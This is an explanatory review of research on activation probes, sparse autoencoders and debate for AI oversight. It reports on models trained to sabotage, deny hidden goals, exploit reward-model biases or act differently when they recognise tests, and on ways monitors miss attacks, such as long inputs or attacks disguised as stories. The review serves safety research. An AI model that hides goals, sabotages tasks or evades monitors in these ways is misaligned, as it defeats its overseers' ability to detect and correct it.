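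In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write training examples of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then removed those that a program could classify by single words such as "trivial". Their best probes combined information from every token in the conversation. The average AUROC was above 0.91 on six other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

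That was comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. The comparison excludes the compute for the activations, because the monitored model has to produce them anyway. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and sends only uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute. This often matched the accuracy of the second monitor alone with a half or a third of the compute.

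The probe still made mistakes based on single words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not once the word "emergency" was removed. It could also miss a request for "responsible money laundering". Better training data helped, and as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved its performance. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, though people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them.

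### Long inputs to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes worked reasonably well on short inputs but missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long one. A linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10, in an input of 900,000 tokens that otherwise score zero, the average is about 0.001. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but so many harmless tokens can still outweigh the few harmful ones.

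Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short harmful passage counts about as much in a long input as in a short one.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on innocent long inputs | Missed attacks disguised as a story |
|---|---|---|---|
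| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches nearly everything but causes more false alarms, because a longer input gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly. Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs also fixed the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The failure on long inputs was therefore a failure of the tool, which researchers could fix by changing either the architecture or the training data.

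Neither change helped much with attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of these but still missed one in five. On an overall error measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%, but Flash cost over 10,000 times as much. Using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. These findings informed Google's deployment of probes in the public version of Gemini.

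### Sabotage by AI agents

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied data and larger probes would work on agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They avoided some arguments about deceptive intent by looking only for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. In most, the evidence that a statement is false appears earlier in the same transcript, so the label does not depend on which model is tested.

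In the main test, an agent received an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden task as well. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer once as "Yes" and once as "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores to decide whether the agent was pursuing the hidden task.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the text of the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe detected sabotaging steps at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the open-weight model Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

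These text monitors could not read the agent's private reasoning, so the result does not show that probes beat a monitor with access to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues imposed this restriction because future models may not reveal their reasoning in readable form. They also chose each threshold on the test data. The agents were following instructions to sabotage rather than deciding to do so themselves.

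Accuracy was still improving when the training set reached its full size, about 153,000 transcripts for this test. Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. Cooney also found, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that lies the models had been told to tell were easier to detect in more capable models. A negative result on a small model may therefore be due to the model's size. Probe architecture mattered less, except on Kimi K3, where probes that combined many layers and tokens scored 0.98 and an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89.

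### Role-play and obedience

A month before *Telling FIBS*, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results for eight earlier types of probe. The researchers had three language models answer factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

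To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answer after the same instruction to play the character. They also built a test in which only the false answer followed the instruction. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Obedient answer is false |
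|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest chat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including some where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

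In ordinary training data, an honest answer is usually also an obedient one, so a probe can learn to detect obedience instead of honesty. The fourth row shows that a larger dataset with the same flaw does not solve the problem. The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. It is linear like the others, but its training data include questions with an instruction to answer falsely. Changing the data was enough to fix the failure, so the data were the main cause.

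Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training data removed that confusion. Its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data is better evidence. There are probably still other confusions that nobody has identified. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's type of probe passed all three of the team's tests for known confusions but scored only 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same instruction.

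The negative results also depend partly on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a model playing a sincere flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails this test, but it may still be measuring something real.

### Different kinds of deception

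In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes in the style of Goldowsky-Dill, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The result was nearly the same on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

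With Goldowsky-Dill's original instructions, the probe scored 0.374 on a dataset in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew. In one example, the probe flagged as deceptive a truthful answer about a safety problem from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The probe may have been reacting to the conflict between honesty and the spokesperson's job. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same data.

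Across ten datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes after seeing the test results. In a fairer test on artificial data, they trained probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, and decided in advance which probe should detect which type. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only eight.

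Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is too varied for one universal detector, and that developers should train probes for the particular kinds they fear. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie. The case against a universal detector is incomplete, however. In nine of the ten datasets, linear probes trained on part of the data scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so a linear probe could extract the relevant information from the activations. *Telling FIBS* later showed that one probe can generalize more widely if its training data are broad enough, though the probe's target was narrower than deception in general.

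### A truth probe that ranks answers backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can fail on a deceptive model because of the probe's training data, rather than because the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it. In a simple game, the prompt tells a model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report that value to an ally and the other value to a rival.

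When the model speaks to an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on such conversations cannot learn which of the two it is supposed to track. With a rival they are opposites, so one fixed probe must satisfy

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a version of Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting truth in conversations with rivals. Its predictions were almost perfectly reversed, so the activations clearly still contained the information. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model and the probe's linear architecture were unchanged, so the fault was again in the training data for the probe.

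The repair requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have before catching the model doing so. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have detected information copied from the prompt instead of anything like a belief. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained model along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The test could not settle whether the model used the information, which is the question Elazar and colleagues had raised about BERT.

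Jayabahu also found that comparing separately trained probes across prompts or versions of a model can be misleading. With 14 prompts and an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B, training a new probe for each prompt gave AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent change in the model came from retraining the probe.

### Models trained to hide a goal

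In the hardest tests, researchers train a model to conceal something, and nothing in the visible conversation shows that it is lying. They first have to check that the model believes what it is supposed to conceal, because otherwise there is no lie to detect. Cooney surveyed seven families of existing models built for such tests and found little evidence that most of them had the intended beliefs. A probe's failure on such a model might therefore not be evidence against the probe.

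Cooney's own models did appear to hold the hidden beliefs, because they mentioned those beliefs in their reasoning and some acted on them in unfamiliar tasks. On these models, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a Goldowsky-Dill probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.75 for both, so the low accuracy was probably partly due to thresholds that were set on ordinary conversations and did not suit these models.

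Hollinsworth and colleagues tried their broader training data on seven of these models and one of their own. They compared denials of a goal the model had with denials of a goal it did not have. Their most flexible probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and its median was 0.908. This suggests much of the earlier failure came from the training data and the probe design. But they kept only lies that were evident from the model's reasoning, which may have left out harder cases.

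They also tried a much simpler baseline, in which they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The baseline's median was 0.913, so although the hidden goals were often detectable, the probe had no advantage over it on the typical model. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probes beat the baseline.

The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to secretly do badly at mathematics, but 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model did not believe it had this goal. They support this with a separate method for interpreting activations. Without such independent evidence, researchers could give the same explanation for any probe that missed a lie.

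The result from the researchers' own model was harder to dismiss. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe detected false denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free customer asked about the goal, it detected only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free customers, and that this persona does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably find nothing, even with this probe.

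## Sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's decision to deprioritise them

A probe can detect only concepts that researchers have chosen in advance. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove that limit by breaking a model's activations down into a list of concepts, including ones nobody had thought of. From 2023, SAEs became one of the most popular tools in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. In March 2025, after spending much of the previous year on SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritising SAE research. The team had tested SAEs on a task where it expected them to have an advantage, and an ordinary linear probe had performed better.

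### How an SAE works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't learn what the model represents by studying its units one at a time. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Any one piece of text involves only a few of these concepts, so an activation x should be roughly the sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

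An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns x into a long list of numbers, z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to get a reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent, and a typical dictionary has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers. Training minimises the average, over activations from a large body of text, of

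loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest numbers in z.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly by using 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ. It can also use 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single latent. Researchers hoped this pressure would give each latent one clear meaning.

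The sparsity penalty can also distort what the latents represent. Suppose the three directions stand for "starts with S", "short" and "short word starting with S". On a short word starting with S, the SAE reduces the penalty by using only the most specific latent, so the "starts with S" latent stays at zero. This is called feature absorption, and it means that anyone using the "starts with S" latent to find words starting with S would miss the short ones.

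To find out what a latent means, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Early SAEs had latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and, by increasing its activation, made a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Some people hoped that SAEs would eventually produce a list of everything a model represents, accurate enough to check for dangerous concepts. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's latents, so researchers mostly measured how well an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents.

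### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. The team wanted a task that people cared about for its own sake and could score objectively. It chose detecting harmful user requests, even when they included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training.

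The team expected SAEs to help most out of distribution. A linear probe can give some weight to every number in an activation, so it can pick up many small accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of these differences.

For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. It added jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a role, to some harmful requests. It also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, for example a request only to count the words in the text. It labelled each example by the user's intent, regardless of whether the model refused. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocent instructions,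 such as repeating the text in capitals.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could fit it and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. Their gap with the linear probe was often small, but the team had predicted that the sparse probes would generalise better.

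The team worried that the test was unfair because its SAEs had not been trained on chat data, so it fine-tuned them on some. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some of the latents, or adding the probe's prompts to the training data made no significant further difference.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUROC on out-of-distribution data by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones, compared with less than 0.003 on in-distribution data. The SAEs were losing some of the information relevant to the task.

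### What the linear probe ruled out

The linear probe was both the baseline and a positive control in this experiment. An SAE probe can fail because of wrong labels, the wrong layer, an impossible test set or a model too weak to recognise harmful intent. The linear probe used the same labels, layer, test set and model, and it was almost perfect. The SAE probes' failure therefore had to come from the SAE itself or the restriction to a few latents, which the linear probe did not share.

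The control can't separate those two, and Smith and colleagues listed four explanations that remained.

| Possible explanation | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form | Better training could help |
| Some relevant directions are missing from the dictionary | A more complete dictionary could help |
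| The dictionary represents misleading clues as well as it represents real ones | Removing the misleading latents could help |

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. If harmful intent does not break down into a few concepts, sparse probing for it failed because the approach was wrong. The other explanations describe problems with the tool.

The team had in effect already tried using SAEs to remove misleading clues. It noticed an SAE latent that responded to question marks, and discovered that only the harmless examples contained questions. It then cleaned up the data, which also helped the linear probe. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the SAEs, because without them the probe might have learned to rely on question marks.

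Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had a more basic objection, that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested a broader idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts that people can understand, and that SAEs were being blamed for that idea's failure. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should work on tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. He would have been satisfied with a score close to the linear probe's, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

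Marks's objection points to a missing control. The linear probe showed that the information was in the activations, but without a perfect SAE, nobody could check whether one could do well on the test.

### Gains that vanished against stronger baselines

The DeepMind result concerned one task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or telling whether a headline came from the front page. They expected SAEs to have little advantage when data were plentiful, so they also made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, mislabelling up to half the examples, or using test data of a different kind from the training data.

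Comparing many SAE probes with many baselines risks picking a winner by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test score improved. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average as a result. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average score when data were scarce or classes were rare, either. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so for those conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. They again found no advantage for SAEs.

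Several results had looked promising at first. Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describe how they were repeatedly fooled:

- SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers chose the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score, they could not reliably pick the winner.
- When they combined SAE latents from every token in a text, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines were reading only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.
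- SAE latents exposed misleading clues in the data. In a collection of human and AI writing, for example, the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. The researchers thought only SAE probes could find such clues until Nanda suggested a simple way of inspecting an ordinary probe, which also worked.

They had wanted SAEs to perform well, which makes the negative result more credible. They also found that newer SAE designs, which reconstruct activations better, brought no statistically significant improvement in probing. If immature tools were the only problem, some improvement might have been expected by then.

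A commenter on their post pointed out, much like Marks, that even an ideal SAE could do worse than the baselines in this comparison. All the probes used the same layer, and a model may not represent the relevant concept in that layer as one or a few directions. In that case, an ordinary probe can do fairly well by combining hundreds of weakly related signals, but a probe limited to 16 latents cannot. Nanda doubted that trying more layers would make a big difference, but agreed that using a single layer somewhat favoured the baselines.

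### Why the team stopped

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. Nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs, so failure on any one task was weak evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues' results on probing also influenced them, as did two other projects. One tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by changing its SAE latents, but simpler methods worked better. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour. They found that asking the model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching latent.

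These failures were not entirely independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, and both used Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs, so a fault in that collection could have affected both results. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main tests on a Llama model with another group's SAEs. Forgetting and steering also depend on different properties of an SAE than probing does.

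The team also gave weight to the shortage of successes. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have had such trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. Most of the clear wins were in narrow or artificial settings, and researchers kept finding defects such as absorption, missing concepts and latents that did not activate on text containing the concept they supposedly represented.

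Some of these defects might have been temporary. A modified design, the Matryoshka SAE, had recently made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the loss. Smith and colleagues said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and made no confident prediction about which would remain. They deprioritised SAE research because they did not think SAEs were promising enough to justify so much of the field's effort. They kept SAEs as a tool and said they might return to the research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. They did not say how much progress would be enough.

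### SAEs with random parts

Later research cast doubt on the measures that had made SAEs look successful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four leading SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. The results could therefore be checked against the true directions, which isn't possible with a real model. Some directions were common and others very rare, as concepts are in real text. All four designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 43%.

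When every direction was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, so the choice of design explains part of the failure. But in the more realistic case, where some directions were rarer than others, even the best design missed most of the rare ones.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while restricting what one part of each SAE could learn. In some, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values. In others, they kept the decoder's directions within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. These tests resemble the randomisation tests for saliency maps, and the scores again changed surprisingly little.

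| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. But calling the closest competitor "random" is slightly misleading, because its encoder was free to learn and its directions could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points. That is enough for a direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated concept (1 would be a perfect match). With the decoder or encoder fixed, the reconstruction score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present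 their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the training in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. They attribute both absorption and poor generalisation to concepts that usually appear together in the training text, so they replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "..." to break up these combinations. Absorption fell, most clearly when few latents were active. Probing scores on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight out-of-distribution datasets rose by about 1.5% on one model and 2.4% on another. Some of the original gap between SAE probes and probes on raw activations was therefore due to a fixable flaw in the SAEs, but the raw-activation probes still did better. The experiment used small SAEs, with 4,096 latents, so larger ones might respond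 differently.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results concern only tasks where a researcher has to name the concept at the start, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Many other good methods exist for these tasks. If researchers have labelled examples, an SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can lose information from the activation but cannot add any.

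Most of the successes had come from questions where the researcher was trying to find out which concept was involved. For example, a researcher might want to know which features of a headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE provides a long list of candidates, whereas an ordinary probe can't suggest any. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher would not have known to look for.

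This explanation fits the results well, but it was proposed after the failures. If researchers accepted it without comparing SAEs with other methods of discovery, no result could count against SAEs. Several groups have since made such comparisons, with mixed results.

SAEs did well at analysing large collections of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes work by a team that included Nanda and Lewis Smith from the DeepMind project. They ran documents through a language model, recorded which latents were active, and looked for latents that were more common in one collection than another. When they compared answers from ten chatbots, they found that Grok-4 was unusually likely to point out ambiguities in a question. Asking a language model to find differences directly took two to eight times as many tokens and turned up smaller differences.

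They also ran a positive control by planting a few odd associations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in a collection of 1,000 documents. The SAE method found them, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents. This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, because the competing method was realistic. However, these associations were in the text, and the SAE could find them even if its latents did not match the concepts the model uses. The token counts also exclude the compute another company had already used to train the SAE.

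### Causes of misbehaviour

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used SAEs to study a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and, as a side effect, had begun to behave badly on other subjects. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, they collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts to find which latents were responsible for the difference.

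Their SAE had about two million latents, too many to test individually. They therefore used the same kind of gradient estimate as attribution patching. For a latent with direction d, the estimated contribution to an answer is

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. The loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. The estimate is large if the latent's direction is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this estimate over the prompts, subtracted the result for good answers from the result for bad ones, and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference. They then steered models with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the resulting answers.

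Many of the latents could make a model behave better or worse. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs on a model that too readily endorsed users' beliefs, and the same latent ranked highest. It activated on emotionally charged political writing. Turning it up made answers provocative and extreme, and in a normal model it increased general misbehaviour by 53% and excessive agreement by 40%. Nobody had specified a provocative style as a search target or suggested that the two faults might share a cause, so this counts as a discovery, and the steering showed that the latent affected the model's behaviour.

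The experiment is less informative about whether the discovery required an SAE. Dupre la Tour and Mossing showed that their way of choosing latents beat an earlier method that picked the latents whose activity differed most between two models. They did not compare it with a method that uses no SAE, such as asking a language model to read the bad answers and describe their style.

### Hidden goals and natural language autoencoders

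The most relevant test for AI safety is whether SAEs can reveal a goal that a model is hiding. Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks, who worked on the study, later noted that searching the model's training data by meaning was also effective, which made the SAEs' success less impressive. In follow-up work, AI agents doing the same kind of audit succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training documents and failed with one trained on other text, so the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

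Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues ran a stricter version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in the scoring.

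The SAE was trained only on generic text, and it did not reliably raise the agent's win rate in any version of the test. It had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented bias in the scoring system. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs mostly recover common directions. It also weakens the case for using SAEs to discover unknown dangers, because a hidden goal is likely to be rare in any text researchers would choose to train them on.

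Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with the natural language autoencoder, a new method that also reconstructs activations but replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. It uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

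Agents with this tool could find the hidden goal without seeing any of the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases in the scoring. The comparison slightly favoured the new tool over the SAE, because the tool started as a copy of the audited model and had already learned from the invented documents, while the SAE was trained only on generic text. But an auditor would have the same advantage with a real model. The tool failed to reveal the goal when the researchers trained it on a later layer. Search alone also worked well when the agent could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents.

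The descriptions can also be wrong. Given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check important findings with other methods. Anthropic used the method this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

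Kantamneni, who had led the most thorough negative study of SAEs, was one of the lead researchers on this project. Researchers could turn away from SAEs and still pursue the broader direction of reading activations without deciding in advance what to look for.

### DeepMind's retrospective and the work that continued

In December 2025, the DeepMind team looked back on the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. As an example of discovery, it cites researchers studying false answers who came across latents that responded to the names of people and things only if the model knew facts about them. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.

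The team did not regret trying SAEs but admitted significant tactical errors. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller reconstruction error would allow people to do. The team thought it had learned far more from proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful intent, and could have made progress much faster by using them from the start.

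By then the DeepMind team had also changed its larger goal from completely reverse-engineering neural networks to understanding them partially, in ways that would help with specific safety problems. The team was disappointed with progress towards the original goal, both its own and other people's, and saw no sign that the reconstruction error of SAEs and similar methods was going away. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly. The team did not rule out complete reverse engineering, but called it one bet among several and wanted to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

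One of its main examples was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% for misbehaviour on existing tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers weakened that recognition by subtracting a single direction from its activations, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing the activations for just two prompts, and SAEs did no better. In this case, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

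Other groups kept working on SAEs, for narrower purposes than listing all of a model's concepts. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to find the causes of bad behaviour in a model without comparing it with a well-behaved version. Narayanaswamy and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think better training objectives can correct many of SAEs' known faults. Three researchers in a fellowship programme contributed early work on "turn-averaged" SAEs to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), where they call SAEs a valuable tool. Even the DeepMind team said it was still excited about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming, provided researchers measure success by whether they find that evidence.

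## Debate experiments with human and model judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides between them. Debate uses only what models write, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders read a model's activations. It is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. In 2022, two experiments found that reading debates did not help people answer questions. In 2023 and 2024, three others, using some questions from the same dataset, found that debate did help judges. The later researchers changed several things at once, including what the judge could read and what they compared debate with.

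### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with simple rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One side's win is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

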